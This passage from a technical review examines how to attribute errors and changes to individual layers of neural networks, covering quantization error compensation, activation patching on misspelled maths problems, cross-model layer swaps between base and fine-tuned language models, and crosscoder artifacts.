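All of this treats the rounding error as separate from the compensation. In practice a small change to a weight may have no effect, because it still rounds to the same value, or it may move the weight to the next grid point. Guo gives a case in which each layer picks the best available weight and the network still gets worse. The only available values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the original weights are 1.4, 2 and 0.72. For an input of 1:

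| | Rounded weights | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.016 |
| Ordinary rounding | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full compensation | 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Compensation reduces the error in the state after layer 2 from 0.8 to 0.2. However, it increases the output error from 0.016 to 0.984, because the last layer would now need a weight of 0.672 and the closest available value is 1. If the last original weight is 1.1 instead of 0.72, the errors after layer 2 stay the same, but the reference output becomes 3.08 and compensation gives the more accurate output.

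### Compensation in trained models

Near-cancellation may be rare in practice. Guo measured $r$ for the weight matrices of two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M. With ordinary rounding and half-strength compensation, compensation can do harm only if $r$ exceeds 0.75, and no matrix exceeded 0.07. When Guo recomputed the rounding, compensation still reduced the output error of every matrix with a measurable correction on the text used to fit the compensation. On other text, it increased the error of up to 12 of Pythia's 48 matrices. These tests changed one matrix at a time and didn't measure the effect on the model's output.

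Guo then ran whole models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, with 4-bit weights and a modified version of QEP. The table gives their perplexity (a measure of next-token prediction, where lower is better) on Wikipedia articles and on *Pride and Prejudice*. The last two columns show results for rules that chose a strength of 0, one half or 1 separately for each group of weight matrices. One rule minimized the group's own output error, and the other the loss of the full network.

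| Model and text | No compensation | Half strength | Lowest group error | Lowest network loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 12.643 | 12.320 | 12.119 | 11.970 |
| Qwen3-8B, novel | 12.875 | 12.618 | 12.665 | 12.613 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikipedia | 8.264 | 8.031 | 8.018 | 8.075 |
| Llama-3-8B, novel | 5.786 | 5.625 | 5.586 | 5.766 |

The figures are averages over three selections of the text used for fitting and choosing. Half-strength compensation beat no compensation in all twelve combinations of model, test text and selection. This is some evidence that inherited error harms prediction, but compensation also changes how later weights round. Guo didn't measure $r$ in these larger models, so cancellation may still have limited the gains.

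On Llama-3-8B, the full network's loss was a poorer guide than the group's own error in all six comparisons, even though it measures the effect on the output directly. In a follow-up, choosing strengths by the network's loss instead of the group's error lowered the loss by 0.021 per token on the text used for choosing, but raised it on new text, by 0.007 on Wikipedia and 0.075 on the novel. Using more text to choose the strengths reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

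Arai and Ichikawa's own results, as Guo summarizes them, are also mostly favourable, with QEP improving perplexity in 53 of 60 comparisons. The seven exceptions were all at 2 bits and had perplexities above 1,000 with or without QEP, so those models were barely usable.

### Choosing which layers to leave unquantized

Engineers often deal with accuracy loss from quantization by keeping a few layers in higher precision. For errors that affect only a small part of the data, PyTorch's *Quantization Accuracy Debugging* recommends finding the layers with high quantization error and considering leaving them in floating point. The advice doesn't specify whether the quantized and floating-point versions of a layer should receive the same input, a choice that can change which layers look worst.

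AMD's *Debugging quantization degradation in Quark* describes a tool that reports both kinds of comparison. Quark simulates quantization with steps that round a set of numbers and convert them straight back to full precision. For each step it can compare:

- the step's output with its own input, which gives the error from that step's rounding;
- the step's input with the values at the same place in the unquantized model, which gives the error inherited from earlier steps;
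- the step's output with those same unquantized values, which gives the combined error.

Each figure averages the relative errors of individual numbers, so numbers close to zero can dominate it. The same-input comparison also uses the quantized model's own activations, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure local error on full-precision activations.

The example in AMD's documentation is an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. From a plot of the inherited errors, AMD concludes that layer 31, the last, is "very sensitive to quantization". The plot alone doesn't support this, because it shows errors that exist before the step in question rounds anything. AMD also gives a better reason, which is that the activations entering one of layer 31's weight matrices span a very wide range, so a grid covering all of it will be coarse. Layer 31 may well be hard to quantize, and the same-input error would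 be a more direct way to check.

In the four-block example, leaving block 1 unquantized reduces the final error from 0.040 to 0.013, while leaving block 3 unquantized reduces it only to 0.038. An engineer who looks only at the growing mismatch would probably keep block 3 in full precision, because the error doubles there. But block 3 doubles the error it receives even in full precision, so leaving it unquantized removes only its local error of 0.002.

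A same-input comparison can also expose faulty software. According to PyTorch, the code for a quantized operation on a particular chip may not match the reference version. If they differ, the layer has a local error even when its rounded weights are what the engineer intended.

Later layers can amplify or shrink a local error, so even an accurate measure of it doesn't give its effect on the output. A complementary test measures that effect by quantizing one block, leaving the rest of the model in full precision and comparing the final output with the original. Because the earlier blocks are intact, the chosen block receives the reference input, and the mismatch just after it is its local error. The later blocks add no error of their own, so any change in the final output comes from that local error alone. In the four-block example, if the gains stayed the same, quantizing only block 1 would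 give a final error of 0.027, and quantizing only block 3 would give 0.0018.

Quantizing only one block tests a claim about the effect of that block's own rounding. It doesn't show what would happen if the engineer restored that block to its original precision in a fully quantized model, where its error may cancel or reinforce errors from other blocks. Testing that requires quantizing everything except the chosen block. Both tests need a separate evaluation of the model for every block.

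The effect of quantizing several layers together may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Harma and colleagues found such a difference when they combined two compression methods across a whole model, rather than quantizing two layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 6-bit format alone raised perplexity from 5.12 to 5.24. Setting two of every four weights to zero, followed by further training, raised it to 9.30. If the two increases added, the combination would give 9.42, but the measured value was 10.68. The same could happen with two blocks that each look safe to quantize alone, so an engineer has to test the final choice of layers together.

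## Misspelled input: three answers to which layer is responsible

A language model that can solve a mathematics problem may get it wrong after a few typos. The same network processes the clean and misspelled texts, so no layer has a faulty version and every local error is zero. Labiosa and colleagues point out that asking which layer is responsible for the failure can still mean at least three things: where the misspellings change the hidden state most, where restoring the clean state brings back the right answer, or where a little retraining best corrects the failure. They measured all three at each depth and found that the answers differ.

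They tested Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used GSM8K problems altered in one of six ways, such as typos, scanning errors, random capitals or homophones.

### Where the hidden states diverge

Labiosa and colleagues measured divergence as the cosine distance between the states for clean and misspelled input, averaged over tokens. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, the divergence is large at the start of the network and partly fades by the last layer, a pattern they call "spike-and-suppress". In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, it starts small and builds up towards the output, a pattern they call "late accumulation". *The Shape of Noise* also reports that vision models amplify and suppress corrupted input in patterns that depend on the architecture.

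On three further kinds of typing error, Llama diverged more than Phi-3.5 but kept more of its correct answers. The distance at the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Llama kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

Within one model, divergence is a little more informative about failure, but only in late layers. For most kinds of misspelling, the problems Phi-3.5 went on to fail had about the same divergence through layer 14 as those it still solved. By layers 28 to 32, the failures had higher divergence, typically by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. If divergence is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen failure would have higher divergence than a randomly chosen success slightly over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

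### Where restoring the clean state helps

For the second measurement, they took problems that a model solved in the clean version but failed in the misspelled version. They replaced the hidden state at one layer of the misspelled run with the one from the clean run and counted how many answers became correct.

They also ran two checks. Patching every layer at once should restore nearly all the answers, and patching in random noise should restore few. They treated a model's patching results as confirmed only if the all-layer patch restored at least 80% of the answers. Phi-3.5, tested on 50 pairs of problems, and Llama, tested on 100, both passed. Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama.

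| Model | Initial divergence gone by the last layer | Answers restored by all-layer patch | Correlation of divergence with single-layer recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 34–60% | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0–5% | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0–5% | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–5% | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21–51% | 60% | +0.39 |

The first column gives the range across kinds of misspelling. The ranges for Llama, Mistral and Qwen exclude homophones, for which 35–40% of the initial divergence faded.

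A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, passed the all-layer check at 85%. Patching a single layer restored 73% of failed answers when the layer was in the first third of the model, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third. But random noise restored 20.5%, so almost any disturbance may be enough to reverse some of these failures. At the last layer, patching in the clean state restored 26.2%, only slightly more than noise.

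### How much the negative correlation shows

The last column of the table is the main evidence that divergence and patching point to different layers. Labiosa and colleagues argue that if both measured the same property with noise, the correlation would be positive. In the two models that passed the check, it is strongly negative.

However, two curves that change steadily with depth will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. In Llama, divergence rises with depth and recovery falls, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed. Replacing the divergence at each layer with the layer's number would give a similar correlation.

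Neighbouring layers also have similar values, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. Labiosa and colleagues estimate the effective number at 3 to 5, but report p-values below 0.001. With three independent observations, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly or reverse perfectly one time in three. With five, they still do so 1.7% of the time. So the p-values look much too small, whatever the true relationship is.

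Phi-3.5 raises a different problem. Labiosa and colleagues describe divergence in spike-and-suppress models as "large at the embedding and early layers". Patching also works best in Phi-3.5's early layers, so one would expect a positive correlation between divergence and patching success, but the reported correlation is −0.88. A correlation that negative requires divergence to be lower in layers 1 to 8, where patching works best, than in later layers.

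Both could be true if the early spike occurs almost entirely at layer 0, where their numbering starts. Suppose the divergence is 1 at layer 0, drops to 0.42 at layer 1 and then rises slowly to 0.50 at layer 32, while patching recovery falls steadily from layer 0 onwards. The model counts as spike-and-suppress because the divergence ends at half its initial value and a straight line fitted to the curve slopes slightly downwards. Yet the rank correlation between divergence and recovery is −0.82.

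These invented numbers show that the published summary figures can be consistent with each other, but they don't establish the actual shape of Phi-3.5's curve. If the real curve has this shape, divergence rises with depth in both models after the first state, and both correlations may reflect little more than opposite trends across depth.

### What restoring a whole state tests

Even a perfectly measured recovery curve would not isolate each layer's contribution, because the clean state at any layer includes the effects of all earlier layers.

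Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". If the experimenter replaces both words with random ones, restoring only the neuron's original output brings back "Prize". The input words and the attention head's output are still corrupted, but the neuron's original output already contains the information they would have supplied.

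A late state in a real network can be just as complete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes patches in Mamba-130M, a small language model fine-tuned on a parity task and a bracket-matching task. Replacing the state at a single position, one block before the output, while leaving the corrupted text before that position unchanged, recovered 97.5% of the lost score on parity and 98.4% on bracket matching.

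If Labiosa and colleagues had replaced everything that later computation depends on, patching any layer would have given 100% recovery, as it did in the spiking speech network in the first section. Recovery varies with depth, so their patch must leave some of the misspelled run in place.

One likely place is the prompt's earlier layers. The model writes its solution one token at a time, and at every layer each new token attends to the prompt's states at that layer. If the experimenter patches the prompt after layer 18, the first eighteen layers still hold states computed from the misspelled text, and every new token attends to them. A deeper patch leaves more of these states in place, so recovery could fall with depth even if no layer were special. Misspelling can also change the number of tokens, leaving some positions without an exact counterpart in the clean run. In describing the patch,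 Labiosa and colleagues don't say how they dealt with either problem.

A narrower patch restores only what one attention or feed-forward step adds to the residual stream. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does this for models that answer multiple-choice questions about blurred or otherwise corrupted images. With one exception, restoring a single step's output recovered no more than about half of the lost margin between the correct option and the others. The step's clean output depends on clean input from earlier layers, so the patch measures how much of the effect passes through the step. The difference originates in the corrupted image.

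### Adapters at different depths

The third measurement was a repair test. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on misspelled GSM8K problems with the correct solutions as targets. Each adapter changed the attention weights in a window of about five neighbouring layers, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The table shows how each adapter changed the model's accuracy on misspelled problems, in percentage points averaged over three training runs.

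| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

They excluded Mistral and Gemma from the comparison. Mistral's adapters did badly at every depth, apparently because the learning rate was too high, and Gemma's accuracy barely changed wherever they put the adapter.

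Most adapters made the models worse at the problems they were meant to help with. The damage was greatest in the middle layers and least in the deepest window, where gains were close to zero. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters, Qwen's gain of 0.3 points became a loss of 0.3 points.

A patch supplies the exact clean state for each problem, while an adapter has to learn a single change to the weights that works for every problem, including clean ones. So restoring the clean state at a layer can work well even when training an adapter there works poorly.

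Labiosa and colleagues also conclude that the layers their diagnostics flag are the worst places for an adapter. The evidence for this is weaker. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered performance by only about one point, while the worst window was layers 10 to 14. When the researchers later trained adapters in that window in Llama, it was also the worst, with a loss of 12.2 points. In Qwen, two measures based on weights and gradients had picked out the worst window, but the patching results had failed the all-layer check.

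Some of the loss may be unrelated to misspelling. Adapters in all layers also reduced accuracy on *clean* problems, by 8 to 14 points, so the training itself was harming the models. Training the same adapters on clean problems would show how much of the loss comes from that harm.

The scores also depended on how the model was tested. An earlier version of the test limited each answer to 100 tokens, so many solutions were cut off before the final number and marked wrong. This favoured adapters that made the model write less. One Phi-3.5 adapter seemed to add 7.3 points under this limit, but lowered the score by 3.5 points when the model had 512 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, where answers are short, most adapters in Phi-3.5 and Qwen had almost no effect, and the largest loss was 1.8 points.

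### When the onset does locate the cause

To explain the damage, Labiosa and colleagues used the comparison from the first section. An adapted model and its frozen original read the same clean text, and their hidden states differ only in the adapted window and the layers after it.

Here the first layer with a mismatch does show where the difference began. Up to the window, the two models have the same input and the same weights, so the window's first layer inherits no error and its entire mismatch must be local error. The window's remaining layers have both local and inherited error, and the layers after the window have only inherited error, because their weights haven't changed.

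The argument requires the states to be exactly identical before the window. But in a misspelled run, the input already differs at the start, so where the difference appears to begin depends on the threshold chosen.

Labiosa and colleagues call the damage to layers after the adapter "cascade disruption". Adapters in early layers caused the most total disruption on clean text, and models with more disruption tended to have lower accuracy on misspelled problems. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that early adapters do harm because they disrupt so many later layers.

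That may be part of the explanation, but a total over later layers will tend to be larger for early windows because more layers follow them. A constant divergence of 0.01 adds up to 0.32 over 32 layers but only 0.05 over five. The explanation also predicts that the earliest adapters do the most harm, but accuracy fell most with adapters in the middle. Within each model, the rank correlation between disruption and accuracy was −0.43 to −0.66, based on only six windows.

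### When patching fails to restore the answer

Patching can also give very different results in similar models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, reworded 677 GSM8K problems without changing their meaning, either by swapping the characters' names or by changing number formats, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then looked at the problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in the new one, which made up 45.1% of problems for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

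For 60 such failures per model, they restored the original hidden states at the token positions that differed, one layer at a time. This recovered the right answer in 43 cases for Llama (71.7%), 3 for Mistral (5%) and none for Qwen. They concluded that failures in Llama are "localized", while those in Mistral and Qwen are spread over many layers or components.

Low recovery shows only that restoring the chosen states wasn't enough while everything else stayed damaged. Two damaged parts may both need restoring, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs both of its inputs. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, notes that single-layer patches could fail either because the mechanism is distributed or because they missed a localized one.

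The patch may also cover the wrong tokens. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports that trained vectors placed before a prompt changed a Qwen model's judgment of a logical argument. At layer 35 of 40, restoring the states of all prompt tokens removed 80% of the change. Restoring only the token where the model gives its answer removed 5%, and restoring only the tokens of the argument removed none. Someone who tried only the last two patches could easily have concluded that layer 35 didn't matter.

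The right tokens to patch also change with depth. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* describes patching corrupted and clean positions separately in a ten-layer model trained on number sequences. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, because attention had carried information from one set of tokens to the other. A patch limited to the altered words therefore tends to lose its effect in deeper layers.

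None of this easily explains why patching recovered no answers in Qwen. If the original and reworded prompts have matching token positions, restoring every altered token before the first layer recreates the original prompt, and the model should give its original answer. A patch just after the first layer should also work often, because only one layer has passed information from the altered tokens to the others. A score of 0 out of 60 across all layers therefore suggests a problem with the patch itself, such as prompts whose tokens don't line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* excludes pairs with different token counts for this reason.

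Han and colleagues don't report an all-layer patch or a random one, either of which would help rule this out. In Labiosa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and a slightly newer version of Mistral both failed the all-layer check. But they still recovered about two thirds of the answers at best, so a weakness of that size wouldn't explain results near zero. The larger Qwen model's 73% recovery in early layers also makes it unlikely that patching works poorly on Qwen models in general.

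Another test by Han and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that Qwen's failures are too spread out for a change at one layer to fix. They set the output of the feed-forward step to zero, one layer at a time. In 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, there was at least one layer where this corrected the answer. Some of these answers may have been close to changing anyway, and a comparison with random disturbances of similar size could have helped check this.

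Han and colleagues also tried repairs. One method added the average difference between original and reworded states at chosen layers. It fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They take this as support for their classification, but the gap between Llama and Qwen is small and could be due to chance. Even in Llama, the repair fixed far fewer failures than patching, which restored 71.7% of answers.

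Han and colleagues fixed 11.3% of Llama's failures by retraining layers 3 to 5, whereas Labiosa and colleagues' early adapters lowered accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Han and colleagues counted how many failed answers became correct, while Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy on all the misspelled problems, including those the model already solved. A repair that fixes 11% of the failures can still lower overall accuracy if it breaks enough answers that were right before.

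## Base and fine-tuned models: crossing early layers with late ones

A fine-tuned model keeps the architecture of its base model, but its weights may differ at every layer. When researchers compare the two models' hidden states on the same text, they often find that the states differ most in the late layers. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) sums up three earlier studies as showing that fine-tuning changes higher layers more than lower ones.

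In one of those studies, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, on three tasks and compared each result with the base model using a similarity measure much like CKA. On Wikipedia sentences, the model trained to find answers in a passage stayed close to the base through layer 7 and then diverged quickly. The model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base at the second-to-last layer. The model trained to parse grammar diverged earlier, at layer 4 or 5.

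The mismatch accumulates from layer to layer, so it can grow with depth even if fine-tuning changed every layer equally. These measurements therefore don't show that the late layers learned the task.

Sometimes the changes that matter most are in earlier layers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) restored groups of neighbouring layers in fine-tuned models to their versions from before fine-tuning and measured how much the loss rose. It tended to rise most where the model's hidden states had changed fastest from layer to layer before fine-tuning. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this was between layers 8 and 14 of 32. However, the relation was weak or absent in the Llama 2 7B base model.

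A large mismatch at late layers has at least three possible explanations. The late layers may have learned something that works whatever state they receive, or something that works only on states prepared by the changed early layers. They may also have learned little and be passing on a change made earlier.

### Freezing layers and patching between models

Merchant and colleagues also froze BERT's first layers at their original weights and fine-tuned only the rest. The model's performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped little until the freezing reached the last two layers. Its performance at finding answers in a passage dropped once three or fewer layers could change, and its parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen than that.

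This shows that BERT's original early states contain enough information for a few late layers to learn the first two tasks. But those late layers adapted to frozen early layers during training. When every layer can change, the late layers may come to depend on changes in earlier layers, and partial freezing can't detect that dependence.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) patched between existing models instead. Each problem lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F..."), and the task is to name what one box contains. Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, each answered 82% correctly.

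In Llama, 72 attention heads (the parts of an attention step that copy information between tokens) could produce the model's full 66% without the other heads. The same heads alone gave the arithmetic models 73% and 72%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have kept most of the original mechanism and added to it.

To find what fine-tuning had improved, they ran a fine-tuned model and Llama on the same problem and replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with the fine-tuned model's, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Patching the heads that transmit the object's position also helped considerably.

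The fetching heads may not have changed much themselves, though, because their outputs also carried the effects of every earlier change. Finding out what the heads' own weights contribute would require running the fine-tuned heads on Llama's hidden states.

### The four-cell test

Yifan Zhou (not the Zhou of the quantization study) makes that kind of swap with a whole stack of late layers in *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026). Zhou cuts both models at the same depth, usually about 60% of the way through, and joins either model's early layers to either model's late layers.

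Zhou first gives both models the same prompt and compares their most likely next tokens. While they agree, Zhou adds the token to the text and continues. At the first disagreement, Zhou defines $Y$ as the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Raising $Y$ by 1 multiplies the odds of the fine-tuned model's token over the base model's token by about 2.7.

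Write $Y_{BT}$ for the score with base early layers and fine-tuned ("tuned") late layers, and name the other three combinations the same way. Replacing the base late layers with the tuned ones has one effect after the base state and another after the tuned state:

$$\Delta_B = Y_{BT} - Y_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_T = Y_{TT} - Y_{TB}, \qquad C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B .$$

$C$ is the interaction from the hand-worked network, measured on a single output number. These invented scores show what each explanation would predict, along with a fourth case in which either half is enough:

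| Explanation | $Y_{BB}$ | $Y_{BT}$ | $Y_{TB}$ | $Y_{TT}$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_T$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers work alone | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Late layers need tuned early layers | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Late layers pass on an early change | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either half is enough | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Each unmixed model has the same score in every row, so only the hybrids can distinguish the explanations. $C$ is zero both when the late layers produce all of the difference and when they produce none of it, so Zhou recommends reporting $\Delta_B$ as well. $\Delta_T$, the effect of the late change within the fine-tuned model, isn't enough by itself to distinguish the first two rows.

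Zhou replaces the states of all tokens at the cut, and the late layers compute everything else from them. The score concerns a single next token, so information can't bypass the patch the way it could in the misspelling experiments.

### Results for released models

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Zhou tested it on mathematics prompts, treating the last 13 of its 32 layers as the late part. The table compares OpenMath2 with the average of five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters.

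| Models | Late effect after base state | Late effect after tuned state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | +3.430 | +3.275 | about −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |

OpenMath2's late layers work as well on states from the base model's early layers, which had no mathematics training, as on states from OpenMath2's own early layers. On the base model's states, they multiply the odds of OpenMath2's token by about 30. This fits the idea that the late layers learned something that works without the fine-tuned early layers. The early layers may have learned something too, since an early change could add its own effect to the score without changing the late layers' effect.

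The late layers of the instruction-tuned models kept only 31% of their effect when they received states from the base models. The interaction between early and late layers was positive in all five model pairs, ranging from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B.

In these five pairs, running the tuned late layers from the base state changed the top choice in 48.6% of cases, but made the tuned model's token the top choice in only 22.3% of cases. More than half of the changes therefore led to some other token.

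After the tuned state, swapping in the tuned late layers changed the top choice in 52.9% of cases. That swap produces the complete tuned model, so in the other 47.1%, the base model's late layers must already have picked the tuned model's token when given the tuned state. The changed early layers were enough in those cases, though all four combinations use the tuned model's output stage. That leaves roughly 30% of cases in which neither half was enough alone, or more if either half alone was enough in some cases. All three explanations seem to be right some of the time, even though the average supports the second.

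Zhou also compared seven released models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 varied prompts. The interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model. It was +0.46 after Tulu's first stage of fine-tuning and +1.73 after the second. Because the models differ in training data, method and amount of training, the comparison can't show which difference matters.

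Two more models, which Zhou trained on plain code and biomedical text, had interactions of −0.002 and +0.018 on those prompts. Zhou concludes that further training doesn't automatically make late layers dependent on early ones. But the interaction is measured in absolute logits, so it will also be small if fine-tuning barely changed the model's predictions on these prompts. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.28.

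### Changing only the cue

To isolate one property of the training, Zhou fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version of each model received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other received it as a made-up code, such as DAX, whose meaning it had to learn. The problems, correct responses and number of training steps were the same for both. Zhou repeated the training with three random seeds and scored the first token of each response.

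| Model and training run | Interaction, ordinary instruction | Interaction, new code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Learning a new code raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The size of the increase varied about threefold between runs, but the interaction rose in all six. If each run were independently as likely to show a fall as a rise, the chance of six rises would be 1 in 64.

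Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already produce a useful state from a familiar instruction, but that those layers must change to interpret a new code. In principle, the late layers could have learned to interpret the code instead.

The versions may also differ in how much they had to learn. The base model can partly follow an ordinary instruction before any fine-tuning, but it can't know what DAX means, so a larger interaction could partly reflect a larger total change. Zhou matched the size of the weight updates, which doesn't guarantee equal changes in the output. After the tuned state, the late swap made the correct token the top choice more often with the new code than with the ordinary instruction, by 53 percentage points in Qwen and 41 in Llama. A large late effect need not bring a large interaction, as in OpenMath2, but dividing each interaction by the total change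 would make the comparison between versions more convincing.

The estimate for Qwen also depends on the token used for comparison. When measured by the correct token's logit alone, the difference falls from 5.56 to 2.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 5.05. For Llama, the difference hardly changes.

Five of Llama's six interactions are negative, so its late changes generally worked better on base states than on fine-tuned ones. Either half may have been able to supply part of the required format, as in the last row of the invented table.

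### Checks and limits

Zhou ran several checks on the method. Putting a model's own state back at the cut reproduced its normal logits exactly, so the patching procedure itself didn't alter them. The remaining checks used the five instruction-tuned pairs:

- **Boundary.** The interaction stayed positive in every pair wherever Zhou made the cut, from 40% depth to just before the final layer. The average peaked at 1.80 with the cut halfway and fell to 0.34 when the late part was only the final layer.
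- **Alignment.** Fine-tuning might have rotated the hidden states, which alone could make the late layers do badly on base states. Zhou fitted the best rotation on half of the prompts and applied it to the others. The interaction went from 1.609 to 1.615.
- **Choice of token.** At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed, only 3% remained. The published averages therefore describe points of disagreement and would be much too high for ordinary tokens.
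- **Readout.** Using the base model's output stage instead of the tuned model's changed the interaction only from 1.680 to 1.704.

The coordinates could fail to match in ways other than a single rotation, and the hybrids may still contain states that neither model would normally produce.

Because the test makes one cut, it can't say which of the layers on either side matter. Moving the cut changes which layers count as late, so the sweep doesn't isolate the contribution of any single layer either. The interaction also has no direction. Rearranging the terms gives

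$$C = (Y_{TT} - Y_{BT}) - (Y_{TB} - Y_{BB}),$$

which compares two replacements of the *early* layers. Zhou calls $C$ "upstream dependence", but one could just as well say that the early change depends on the late one. It doesn't identify the circuit that connects them.

An interaction at one token may have little effect on a complete answer. Zhou also scored fixed continuations of up to eight tokens, and the interaction remained positive. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Zhou took a point where the tuned and base models chose different tokens and made the tuned model continue from one or the other. It reached the right answer slightly more often from its own token, by 3.2 percentage points in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and 2.5 in Tulu. So the choice of token can matter, but neither experiment let the hybrid models generate their own answers.

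### Listing the features that differ

Other researchers study *what* differs between the hidden states of a base model and its fine-tuned version. A common tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It describes the states of both models at a given layer as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might correspond to a request for harmful instructions.

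For each token, a crosscoder computes one strength $f_j$ per feature and uses it for both models, but each model has its own vector for that feature. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructed states are

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

If a feature's base vector has length zero and its chat vector doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features also exist in the base model. The fault lies in the original training penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

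$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and fix $f_j$ at 1. With a penalty weight of 0.6, a base vector of length $x$ adds $(0.3 - x)^2 + 0.6x$ to the loss, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The chat vector shrinks only to 0.7. The crosscoder therefore omits a feature that the base model has, because including it would raise the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

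The penalty also stays the same when a shared feature is split into a base-only and a chat-only one, because the total length of the vectors doesn't change. Minder and colleagues reduced both problems with BatchTopK, a training method that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the vectors' lengths. A split feature then counts twice toward the limit.

The original kind of crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were each trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original kind labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but a test indicated that the base model's states also contained most of them. By the same test, most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were absent from the base model's states.

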